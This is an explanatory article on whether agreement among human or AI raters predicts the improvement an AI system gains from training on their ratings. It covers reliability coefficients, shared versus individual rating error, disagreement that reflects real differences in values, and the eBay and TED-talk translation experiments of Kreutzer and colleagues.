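# Does agreement among raters predict how much a system improves? Reliable, accurate and misleading feedback

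## How systems learn from ratings, and what reliable and accurate mean

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots and translation programs, on ratings of the systems' own outputs. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, scores an answer or picks the better of two, and training then makes the system produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The result depends on the quality of the ratings, which developers can seldom check directly because they would need to know the right ratings already. They can more easily check whether the raters agree with one another.

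Suppose a developer asks two groups of ten people to mark the same 1,000 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Two members of the first group, picked at random, give the same verdict on 90% of the answers, compared with 70% in the second group. The developer can afford to keep only one group and will train the chatbot on its ratings. These percentages alone aren't enough to choose the better group. The first is better if the second group disagrees out of carelessness. But the second is better if its members check the facts and make scattered mistakes, while the first group agrees because all its members approve anything long and confident.

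### From ratings to a trained system

Training starts with the system producing outputs for a set of prompts, often several for each. Raters then judge the outputs in one of two formats. On a scale, a rater scores a single output, for example from one to five points. In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt. People use scales differently, so one rater's four may be another's three, though a developer can partly correct for this by rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. Pairwise comparisons need no common scale, but they do not record whether both outputs were good or both were bad.

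People cannot rate fast enough for what comes next, which may require scores for millions of outputs. So the developer trains a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an output and predicts the score that raters would give. With scale ratings, training adjusts the reward model to shrink the average squared gap between its predictions and the ratings. With pairwise choices, a common method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

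P(raters prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*a*) − r(*b*)))

Here r(*a*) and r(*b*) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training searches for scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The system itself changes only after that. Researchers call the system at this stage a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored above average and lowers it for the rest. This repeats many times, usually without anyone reading the outputs. Finally, the developer tests the trained system on new prompts, ideally against a standard not used in training. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback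 for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, ran this loop on a German-to-English translation system with university students as raters.

The reward model's score is a stand-in for quality, so it helps to keep two quantities apart. The proxy reward is the score on which the system trains. The true reward is the score that an output would get from somebody who judged its quality correctly. Downstream improvement is the gain in average true reward:

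improvement = (average true reward after training) − (average true reward before training)

Training increases the average proxy reward but never uses the true reward. A rising proxy reward is evidence of improvement only to the extent that the two rewards are correlated on the outputs the trained policy produces.

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can replace the rater. It compares a final answer in mathematics with an answer key, or runs code against a set of tests, and marks the output right or wrong. That mark can serve as the reward without a reward model. Verifiers also make mistakes. They may reward a wrong output (a false positive), such as code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs, or fail to reward a right one (a false negative), perhaps because the answer was in an unexpected format. A verifier that runs a fixed check will give the same output the same mark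 every time, even when the mark is wrong. Much of the controlled research on consistent errors uses verifiers because experimenters can build a known error into them, which is hard to do with people.

### A scale that reads three kilos too high

Inter-rater reliability is how much different raters agree on the same items, beyond what chance would produce. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater gives the same judgement when shown an item again. A rater who is inconsistent with their own earlier judgements will not consistently match other raters either. Accuracy is how closely ratings match the quality that the developer wants to measure.

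Authors use the terms "reliability" and "accuracy" differently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, treats accuracy as the strongest kind of reliability, but recommends measuring agreement between raters because a trusted standard to compare them with is rarely available. Others separate accuracy from reliability and use the term "validity".

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high shows why it is useful to separate reliability from accuracy. Someone who weighs 70 kilos steps on it five times and reads 73 every time, so the scale is perfectly reliable but inaccurate. Averaging would help if the readings varied randomly, but it can't remove a constant error. A second scale from the same faulty batch wouldn't help either, because the two would agree. Only a better instrument would reveal the error. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from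 The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives a version of this example in which the better instrument is the scale at the doctor's office.

A scale that adds three kilos to everybody still puts people in the right order. Similarly, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output does no harm, because reinforcement learning depends on which outputs score higher than others. A harmful error is more like a scale that adds three kilos only to people in boots. Raters make this sort of mistake when they give an extra point to every long answer, or to every answer that contains a certain keyword. This error is systematic because it recurs whenever an output has a particular property. A random error, such as a slip of the finger, is equally likely for all outputs of the same quality, whatever their other features.

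### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages of agreement mislead, because raters who judge blindly also agree some of the time. Two people who toss coins to choose between two labels will match on about half the items. The usual correction is a ratio:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

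Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two people label 100 utterances from a dialogue as statements or as requests for information:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 of the 100. Rater A used "statement" 30% of the time and rater B 40%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and the ratio is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This version of the ratio, which estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each label, is called Cohen's kappa. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published it in 1960.

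Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison. Suppose each member of the first group accepts 95% of the chatbot answers. Two such raters would agree by chance on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), so their actual 90% is slightly worse than chance, and the coefficient is about −0.05. Their agreement would be 90% if no two members rejected the same answer. If each member of the second group accepts half the answers, two of them would agree by chance on 50%, and their actual 70% gives a coefficient of 0.4. The second group is then more reliable, even though its members agree less often.

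Cohen's kappa in its original form handles two raters and unordered categories. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff devised a more general coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For unordered categories, this amounts to the ratio above, with chance estimated from all the raters' labels pooled together. On the 100 utterances, alpha (0.344) and kappa (0.348) are almost the same, but alpha also works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with graded scales. If the steps on a five-point scale count as equal, alpha weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one against a five weighs sixteen times as much as a four against a five.

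That choice of weights can matter a lot. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) uses data from five people who rated up to 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how strong each article made a political challenger look. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the points as ordered and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated labels, because most differing ratings were only one point apart.

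Riezler and Hagmann (2021), in *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, object that correcting for chance makes the coefficient jump wildly. In one of their examples, two raters mark eight items, both giving a 1 to the last item and a 0 to all the others, and alpha is 1. If one rater changes that single 1 to a 0, alpha drops to 0, although the two still agree on seven of the eight items. Artstein and Poesio defend this kind of behaviour on the grounds that when one category is very common, indiscriminate labelling also yields high agreement, so what matters is whether raters agree on the rare category. Their defence seems right for a chatbot whose answers are mostly fine, since the raters are there to catch the few bad ones. But when the sample is small or lopsided, the coefficient may depend on only a few items.

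### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient against two thresholds, 0.67 and 0.8. Both come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts. Carletta (1996) brought them into computational linguistics in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, which treats values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in the textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below that level.

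These thresholds are conventions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff, who proposed them, first described the 0.67 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious" and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers follow a different convention and generally treat values above 0.4 as adequate. Reidsma and Carletta call the 0.8 rule irrelevant to training a model, because disagreement affects a learning algorithm differently from a correlation, and they consider the form of the disagreement more important than its amount.

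Coders can reach a middling alpha, well above chance, on terms that none of them understand. In an oral history from the Annenberg School for Communication (2023), Krippendorff recalls an early experiment from a study of television violence in the late 1960s, the project for which alpha was invented. A Dutch colleague, Marten Brouwer, listed Dutch words for types of personality, choosing words without English equivalents, and had coders who knew no Dutch apply them to television characters. Alpha was 0.44. Krippendorff guesses that the coders were responding to the sound of the words.

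### The argument in two links

Developers still have a plausible reason to want reliable ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues state that more reliable ratings give a better reward model, which gives a better system. If both claims are true, a developer with two groups of raters can measure agreement within each group, correct it for chance and keep the group with the higher coefficient.

The first link assumes that disagreement accounts for much of the error in the ratings. If the raters' main mistake is one they share, higher agreement does not remove it. The second link assumes that a reward model that predicts quality well on the outputs raters saw will also do so on the outputs the policy later produces, which training has selected for high proxy reward.

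Reliability may not predict improvement even if more reliable ratings tend to produce more accurate reward models and more accurate reward models tend to produce more improvement. Suppose that, across many training projects, reliability correlates at 0.6 with the accuracy of the reward model, and that accuracy correlates at 0.6 with downstream improvement. The correlation between reliability and improvement could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the two correlations sum to more than one, so two equal correlations would each have to exceed about 0.71.

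## What agreement between raters says about accuracy

Choosing raters by their agreement makes sense if raters who agree more are also more accurate. Whether they are depends on the kind of mistakes they make. To see why, split each rating into three parts:

rating = quality + shared error + individual error

Shared error is a mistake that all the raters in a pool make about an output, such as an extra point because the answer is long. Individual error is everything else that moves one rater's score, like a slip of the finger or a personal dislike of bullet points. Suppose for now that the three parts are uncorrelated across outputs, that different raters' individual errors are unrelated, and that all raters are equally error-prone. The variances, which measure how much each part differs from output to output, then simply add up:

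total variance = quality variance + shared variance + individual variance

When two raters score the same outputs, their scores rise and fall together only because of quality and shared error. The correlation between the two raters is therefore the proportion of the total variance that comes from these two parts. This is the reliability of a single rater:

reliability = (quality variance + shared variance) / total variance

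For scores on a scale, Krippendorff's alpha with squared weights estimates nearly the same quantity if the raters use the scale the same way.

Accuracy is the correlation between the ratings and quality. Since neither kind of error varies with quality, the covariance of ratings and quality is just the quality variance. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

correlation with quality = √(quality variance / total variance)

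Variance from errors that raters share counts towards reliability but not towards accuracy. The correlation between ratings and quality therefore cannot exceed the square root of reliability, and it equals that limit only when the raters share no error. A reliability of 0.49, for example, allows a correlation of at most 0.7. Reliability sets no lower limit on the correlation, because as shared error grows, reliability approaches 1 while the correlation approaches 0.

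Psychologists have used a simpler split since Charles Spearman wrote about measurement error in 1904. The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* defines an observed score as a true score plus an error, and shows that the observed score's correlation with the true score is the square root of reliability. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the theory defines the true score as the average over many repeated measurements. According to the text, that average isn't the truth if the errors lean in one direction. When many raters replace the repeated measurements, the "true score" is quality plus the error the raters share.

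### Averaging over raters

Averaging shrinks individual error and leaves shared error untouched. When *k* raters score an output, the individual variance of their average is *k* times smaller, while the quality variance and shared variance stay the same. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on 353 pairs of words, which people rate from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. They collected 13 ratings of each pair from online workers, then repeated the process. Between the two rounds, alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula closely predicted this rise from only two ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh conclude that anyone who uses averaged ratings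 should report the reliability of both the averages and the single ratings.

The 0.940 means that another 13 people would produce almost the same averages, whether or not those averages are accurate. If people tend to mistake related words, such as "coffee" and "cup", for similar ones, the averages from both rounds contain that mistake.

The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five AI judges from different model families, so it treats the result as an upper-bound estimate.

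### Two pools of raters

Reliability and accuracy can differ widely, as an invented example with two pools of raters shows. Raters in pool A make large individual errors but no shared ones, while raters in pool B make small individual errors and share a large one.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality variance | 1 | 1 |
| Shared variance | 0 | 3 |
| Individual variance | 3 | 0.2 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.25 | 0.95 |
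| Correlation with quality, one rater | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with quality, average of 12 raters | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Gain in quality from picking the best of 16 outputs, with 12 raters (standard deviations) | 1.58 | 0.88 |

Pool B is well above the 0.8 threshold for reliability, and pool A would fail by any convention. Yet a single rater from either pool is about equally accurate. With more raters, pool A becomes more accurate than pool B because its raters' errors cancel. Two raters from pool A reach a correlation of 0.63 with quality, while pool B can't exceed 0.50 with any number of raters. Pool A would need 60 raters to match the reliability of one rater from pool B, but the average of those 60 would correlate with quality at 0.98.

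The last row shows the improvement these correlations would produce. Suppose the system produces 16 outputs for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average rating. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 16 outputs is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so perfect ratings would yield that much improvement. If the rating errors are normally distributed too, imperfect ratings yield 1.77 multiplied by their correlation with quality. Pool A therefore yields 0.89 × 1.77, or 1.58 standard deviations, and pool B yields 0.88. A developer who chose pool B because it was more reliable would have given up nearly half the improvement available from pool A.

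Shared error in this example is unrelated to quality, which is often unrealistic. Raters who like long answers will do better than the table suggests if long answers tend to be good. In general,

correlation with quality = √reliability × correlation between quality and (quality + shared error)

The ceiling still holds because the last correlation can't exceed 1, but accuracy can vary widely below it. If pool B's shared error correlates with quality at 0.3, one rater's reliability is 0.96 and the ratings' correlation with quality rises to 0.66. If the shared error correlates with quality at −0.3, perhaps because raters reward confidence and confident answers are more often wrong, reliability is 0.94 but the ratings' correlation with quality is only 0.27. At −0.6, reliability is still 0.91, but the ratings' correlation with quality drops just below zero, so the raters on the whole slightly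 prefer worse outputs.

Reliability also depends on which outputs the raters see. If the standard deviation of the outputs' quality doubled, raising the variance from 1 to 4, pool A's reliability would rise from 0.25 to 0.57 even if its raters were no more careful. A developer can therefore compare two pools' reliability fairly only if both rate the same outputs.

### Comparing raters with an outside standard

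As with the bathroom scales from one faulty batch, only an outside standard can reveal a shared error. For ratings, that standard is often the judgement of experts, which will contain errors of its own. Spearman showed that random error on either side weakens, or "attenuates", the correlation between two measures, and proposed a correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of standard)

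The corrected correlation estimates how strongly the two measures would correlate if each were averaged over enough raters to remove individual error. Suppose each expert has a reliability of 0.64 and the experts share no error. A single rater's correlation with a single expert is 0.40 in pool A and 0.39 in pool B, so the pools look equally good. The corrected correlations are 1.00 for pool A and 0.50 for pool B, which means that pool A needs only more raters, while pool B has a problem that more raters won't fix. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a similar method, called cross-replication reliability, for comparing a group of ordinary raters with a group of experts. It divides the chance-corrected agreement between the groups by the square roots of the agreement within each.

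The correction is only as accurate as the experts' standard. If the experts made exactly the same error as pool B, the results would be reversed, with pool B at 1.00 and pool A at 0.50.

Raters can also agree closely with a sound standard and still make sizeable errors, because alpha measures disagreement relative to how much the items differ. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* estimates how large those errors can be. Three experts made 300 time measurements from video, and the researchers averaged the results into a reference. They then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different mixtures of systematic and random error to the reference, and worked out the worst error compatible with each value of alpha. A new group of trained people all scored above 0.9 against the reference, so they would all have passed the usual threshold of 0.8. The threshold derived from the simulation rejected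 one of them for relatively high error.

### Private habits and common ones

Individual error can come from a rater's stable habits or from occasional slips. Suppose pool A's individual variance of 3 consists of 2 from habits, which differ from rater to rater, and 1 from slips. Raters who see the same outputs again will repeat their habits but not their slips. Intra-rater reliability is then (1 + 2) / 4, or 0.75, while inter-rater reliability is only 0.25, because habits add to a rater's consistency over time but not to agreement between raters.

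A developer who pays for twelve ratings of each output gets more accuracy from twelve raters than from one. In pool A, single ratings from twelve raters together have a correlation of 0.89 with quality. Twelve ratings from one rater have a correlation of only 0.57, because the same habit affects all of them.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends measuring how consistently raters agree with themselves as well as with each other, to tell ambiguity from subjectivity. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, the item or the instructions may be unclear. If they are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the judgement probably depends on who makes it.

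Neither coefficient can reveal a habit that all the raters share. If pool B's individual errors are all slips, its inter-rater and intra-rater reliability are both 0.95. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of education coders who define "student engagement" as raising hands. They could agree perfectly, with one another and with themselves, and an AI system trained on their labels would still miss every student who was quietly engaged.

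Disagreement is sometimes the only clue that a systematic error exists. In the 1790s the British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed an assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose star timings did not match Maskelyne's own. According to the Personality Project, later investigators found that observers differ from one another in consistent ways. The mismatch was evidence that at least one of the two men had a consistent error, though it couldn't show which. If both had been late by the same amount, their records would have agreed and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

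### Easy and hard items

The calculations so far treat all items as equally difficult. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) instead divides items into easy ones, on which all raters agree, and hard ones, on which each rater in effect flips a coin. Coin flips sometimes match, so some of the labels that raters agree on are guesses, and the paper's model estimates how many.

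Suppose two raters label 1,000 items, both labels are equally common, and the raters agree on 900, which gives a kappa of 0.8. If raters disagree only on hard items, where each guesses at random, then all 100 disagreements are hard items. Two random guesses match half the time, so there are probably about 100 more hard items among the 900 agreed ones, or 11%. The true figure could be higher by chance, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put it at no more than 13.8% with 95% confidence.

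Now suppose five raters label 1,000 items and agree unanimously on only 660. Kappa is most likely about 0.64, below even the lenient threshold of 0.67. But five raters who guessed by tossing coins would all agree on only about one item in 16, so at most 5% of the 660 agreed labels are guesses, with the same confidence. A developer who went by kappa would keep the first set of labels and discard the second, although a smaller share of the agreed labels in the second are guesses. Keeping only the agreed labels does leave fewer items.

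In this model, if 800 of the 1,000 items are easy, adding a third rater to the original two lowers the upper limit from 13.8% to 7.7%. With two raters, the limit falls to 5% only if they disagree on at most 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. In one real project, two raters classified 992 noun phrases and disagreed on 121. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate that up to 15% of the labels the two raters agreed on could be guesses.

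They call the model a simplification, since items can vary in difficulty and people make slips on easy ones. Their own work on metaphor gives some evidence for the coin flips, because people who looked again at their labels after four to eight weeks withdrew some of them. The model's greater weakness for judging accuracy is that it counts unanimous labels on easy items as correct, and an item that fools all five raters counts as easy. Hard items may also resemble one another, so that guesses about them form a pattern a learning system picks up. Reidsma and Carletta examined a related danger by simulation.

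Beigman Klebanov and Beigman advise testing systems only on items that the raters agree on because, they say, nobody can yet tell what the correct label of a hard item is. When people rate chatbot answers, some items may have no single correct label.

### When people have good reasons to differ

Accuracy, as defined so far, assumes that every output has one true quality. That is reasonable for a sum or a translation of a train timetable, but less clearly so for advice about a family quarrel, where two thoughtful people may want different things from an answer. Individual error, in the three-part split, would then include real differences in what is good for different people. Several papers from 2026 argue that developers mistake such differences for noise. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, cautions against taking low agreement as evidence of poor data and recommends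 also reporting how the labels are spread and whether subgroups disagree systematically.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when three experts rated an AI system's answers in mental health conversations, the reliability of a single rater was below 0.40 on every factor, and alpha was negative on four. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, including different views of how far an AI system should go in such conversations. Carelessness is a poor explanation for a clearly negative alpha, since random ratings push it towards zero. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, so the sign alone doesn't prove that the experts ranked the answers in opposite orders.

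Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, go further and argue that the usual rating formats can create agreement that isn't there. They point out that 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. A rater asked for the better answer must still choose one. Chua and colleagues instead asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. Training on a single winner for those prompts would discard answers that most of the judges found acceptable.

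One objection is that some participants accept almost anything. Chua and colleagues reply that participants who accepted more answers were no more likely to accept unpopular ones, and that the written reasons for accepting an answer often reflected a coherent point of view. The first reply doesn't rule out random acceptance, which would also produce no link between how many answers people accept and how popular those answers are. The 79% is weak evidence too. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged (65%), and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. On the stricter test of unanimous approval, 21% of prompts had more than one accepted answer, against about 18% expected at random. The written reasons are therefore the main evidence of real pluralism in this study.

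The best general reply to the pluralist argument is that a disagreement alone doesn't show what caused it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies where people draw the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, is sympathetic to pluralism but concedes this point. With three raters per post, a two-to-one split may reflect a difference in values, or one person may have misread the post. The paper suggests using larger pools of raters and collecting information about their backgrounds to find out which.

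Even when the differences between raters are real, the developer still has to decide what the ratings should measure. Suppose half of a chatbot's users consistently prefer short answers and the other half consistently prefer detailed ones. The average rating will score the two styles equally, which is accurate if the target is average satisfaction across users but useless if the target is each user's own satisfaction. Raters who all like detail will also agree much more than a mixed pool, but their ratings will all be wrong in the same way for users who want short answers. A developer who chooses the pool that agrees most may therefore simply be choosing the least varied one.

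### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt the pluralist assumption that each rater has a view. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such "non-attitudes" from genuine preferences, from preferences that people construct on the spot, and from failures of the rating task, such as careless reading.

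The researchers looked for all four in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same chatbot reply to "Hello". Another 14 looked like preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

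Averaging many inconsistent ratings can recover weak preferences, such as that of someone who prefers answer A to answer B three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but deny that the rest of the inconsistency averages out, as it should if raters were purely guessing and favoured neither answer. In PluriHarms, a collection of people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

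Part of that difference may come from the scale. The Personality Project mentions people who sort chicks by sex. Any mistake about a male chick must go towards "female", so the errors don't average to zero. Similarly, a careless score for an extremely harmful prompt can hardly be too high, so if most of the prompts were harmful, careless raters would look lenient. Their errors would pull the average scores towards the middle of the scale. That can push a prompt across a fixed line between harmful and harmless, but it doesn't change the order of the prompts if the same mixture of raters judges them all. This kind of error would therefore do less damage than the 18.6% suggests to a reward that depends on which output scores higher. The problem would be more serious if the raters were responding to wording. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's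 safety systems and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

Asking raters to judge some items more than once would help to separate pluralism from missing preferences. Raters with settled but different values should repeat their own answers while disagreeing with one another, whereas raters with no view should also contradict themselves. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also answer consistently, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Clearer instructions could correct that misunderstanding but would not settle a difference in values. To tell the two apart, a developer has to ask raters what they thought the question meant.

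## The translation study that linked reliability to improvement

The argument that reliable ratings make a better reward model, and so a better system, comes from a small experiment with student raters. The researchers ran it after a much larger experiment with online shoppers had failed. They suspected that the shoppers' ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

### 148,000 star ratings

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes the failure. eBay's Spanish site showed machine translations of English product titles, which shoppers could rate from one to five stars. The researchers obtained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles and averaged them by title, although about two thirds of the titles had only one rating. They hoped to use the ratings to improve a translation system that had not been trained on product titles.

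They measured improvement with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a system's output matches a person's translation of the same text, called the reference. BLEU takes the proportion of the output's words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄), and combines the results:

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

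The brevity penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. It stops a system from scoring well by leaving out difficult text.

Suppose the reference translation is "I gave my usual talk and then she looked at me". If a system writes "thought" instead of "gave", as one did in the student experiment, its output still matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 7 of 9 triples and 6 of 8 four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of 81. "I delivered my normal lecture and afterwards she looked at me" is a good translation but scores only 27. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes such cases matter less, but BLEU is still only a stand-in for true reward.

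The system scored 28.4 BLEU before training on the star ratings and 28.2 after. The researchers then shuffled the ratings among the titles and trained again. The score was again 28.2, so the real ratings had been no more useful than random ones.

A second method first trained a reward model on the star ratings. BLEU stayed at 28.4, while the reward model's score for the translations rose by 1.5 points from 53.9. That score was a poor guide to quality. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a doctoral dissertation (Kreutzer, 2020), reports that putting the words of every translation in random order lowered the score by only 0.6 points, and that deleting the translations altogether still left a score of 28.9.

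The training methods could work. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the star ratings with scores computed from reference translations, the first method reached 30.2 BLEU and the second 31.1. Shuffling these scores brought the first method back down to 28.2. The problem was therefore mainly the star ratings, though the computed scores had the advantage of being closely related to BLEU.

### What was wrong with the stars

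Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that the shoppers' star ratings were not reliable enough. They had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.12), and their average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. Three more annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and, by majority vote, accepted only 42%, tending to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones.

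The researchers couldn't calculate how much the shoppers agreed with one another, because they had only the average rating for each title. The low agreement among the experts doesn't fully explain the lack of correlation. If one expert's reliability is 0.12, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.29, and perfectly accurate ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.54. This figure is rough, since kappa ignores how far apart two ratings are, but it is well above −0.05.

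The shoppers may have rated almost at random, or they may have rated something other than the translation. Kreutzer and colleagues mention the product, its picture and satisfaction with the purchase as possible influences. For example, shoppers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, which the experts rated 4.7 on average. If everyone who disliked a product marked down its title, the stars would be reliable but useless for improving translations. Shuffling can't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the stars carry no information about translation quality.

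### Learning from searches instead

The same study had more success with a signal that shoppers gave without being asked. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that a shopper who clicked on a title would be happy with a translation that used the shopper's own words. They collected about 164,000 clicks and rewarded the system for each word in its translation that also appeared in the query. If a shopper had searched for a bicycle lock as "candado", the system received a larger reward for using that word than for using "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock.

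After this training the system scored 34.5 BLEU, six points more than at the start, but the queries contributed little of that gain. A system that learned to imitate the site's existing translations, with no information about which were good, reached 34.4. Kreutzer reports that the difference is not statistically significant. Training only on titles with five stars gave 34.3 BLEU, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, so imitation explains that gain too.

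The queries did change which words the system chose. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% at the start to 68%, compared with 63% for imitation alone. The system was trained to increase something close to this share, so the rise is better evidence of a higher proxy reward than of better translations. The translations also needed slightly fewer corrections to match the references.

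Kreutzer attributes the better result to lower noise in the search signal, but the study did not measure the reliability of the clicks. The matching rule is perfectly consistent, like any fixed check, but it has an obvious systematic error. Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine it with imitation because otherwise the system would have learned to produce only query words.

### Thirty students and 800 translations

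In the next experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues chose the raters and the translations themselves. They translated German transcripts of TED talks into English with two systems, one trained on general text and the other also adapted to TED talks. They then selected 400 sentences for which the two translations were similar in length but far apart on an automatic measure of quality. The resulting 800 translations probably varied more in quality than a random selection would have, and wider variation tends to raise reliability.

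Sixteen university students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Another 14 saw both translations of a sentence and chose the better one or declared a tie. All were fluent in both languages, and none saw a reference translation. To measure how consistent each student was, the researchers repeated 200 translations for the first group and 100 pairs for the second, in a different part of the questionnaire.

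Agreement between students was low in both formats, with an alpha of 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the pairs. Students agreed better with their own earlier answers, with an average alpha of 0.40 on the five-point scale and 0.51 on pairs, though with so few raters the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. Those who used the scale said it was hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other, or to score a long sentence with one serious mistake. Those who compared pairs had trouble when both translations were about equally bad.

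The researchers then tried to raise agreement. Rescaling each student's five-point ratings to the same average and spread lifted alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. Pairwise judgments have no equivalent correction. Next they removed the students who contradicted themselves most, which raised alpha to 0.51 among the eight left in the five-point group and to 0.39 among the five left in the pairs group. Removing the most disputed translations instead raised alpha less, to 0.32 and 0.35. None of these values reaches even the lenient threshold of 0.67.

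### From the ratings to a better system

The researchers averaged the students' ratings of each translation and trained reward models on the averages. For the pairs, they used the proportion of students who preferred each translation. They then tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations by comparing the models' scores with the translation error rate. This rate is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. A good reward model gives high scores to translations with few errors, so its scores should have a strong negative correlation with the error rate.

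Finally, the researchers trained the general system on TED talks. The system produced several translations of each sentence, and the reward model scored them. For comparison, the researchers also trained reward models on "clean" scores for the same 800 translations. A program computed these scores by comparing each translation with its reference. In another run, the researchers used no reward model, and the program scored every translation the system produced during training.

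| Source of the reward | Alpha between raters | Reward model's rank correlation with error rate | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 27.0 |
| Pairs, all students | 0.24 | −0.13 | 27.8 |
| Pairs, filtered | 0.39 | −0.13 | not reported |
| Five-point, standardized | 0.28 | −0.22 | 28.1 |
| Five-point, standardized and filtered | 0.51 | −0.23 | 28.1 |
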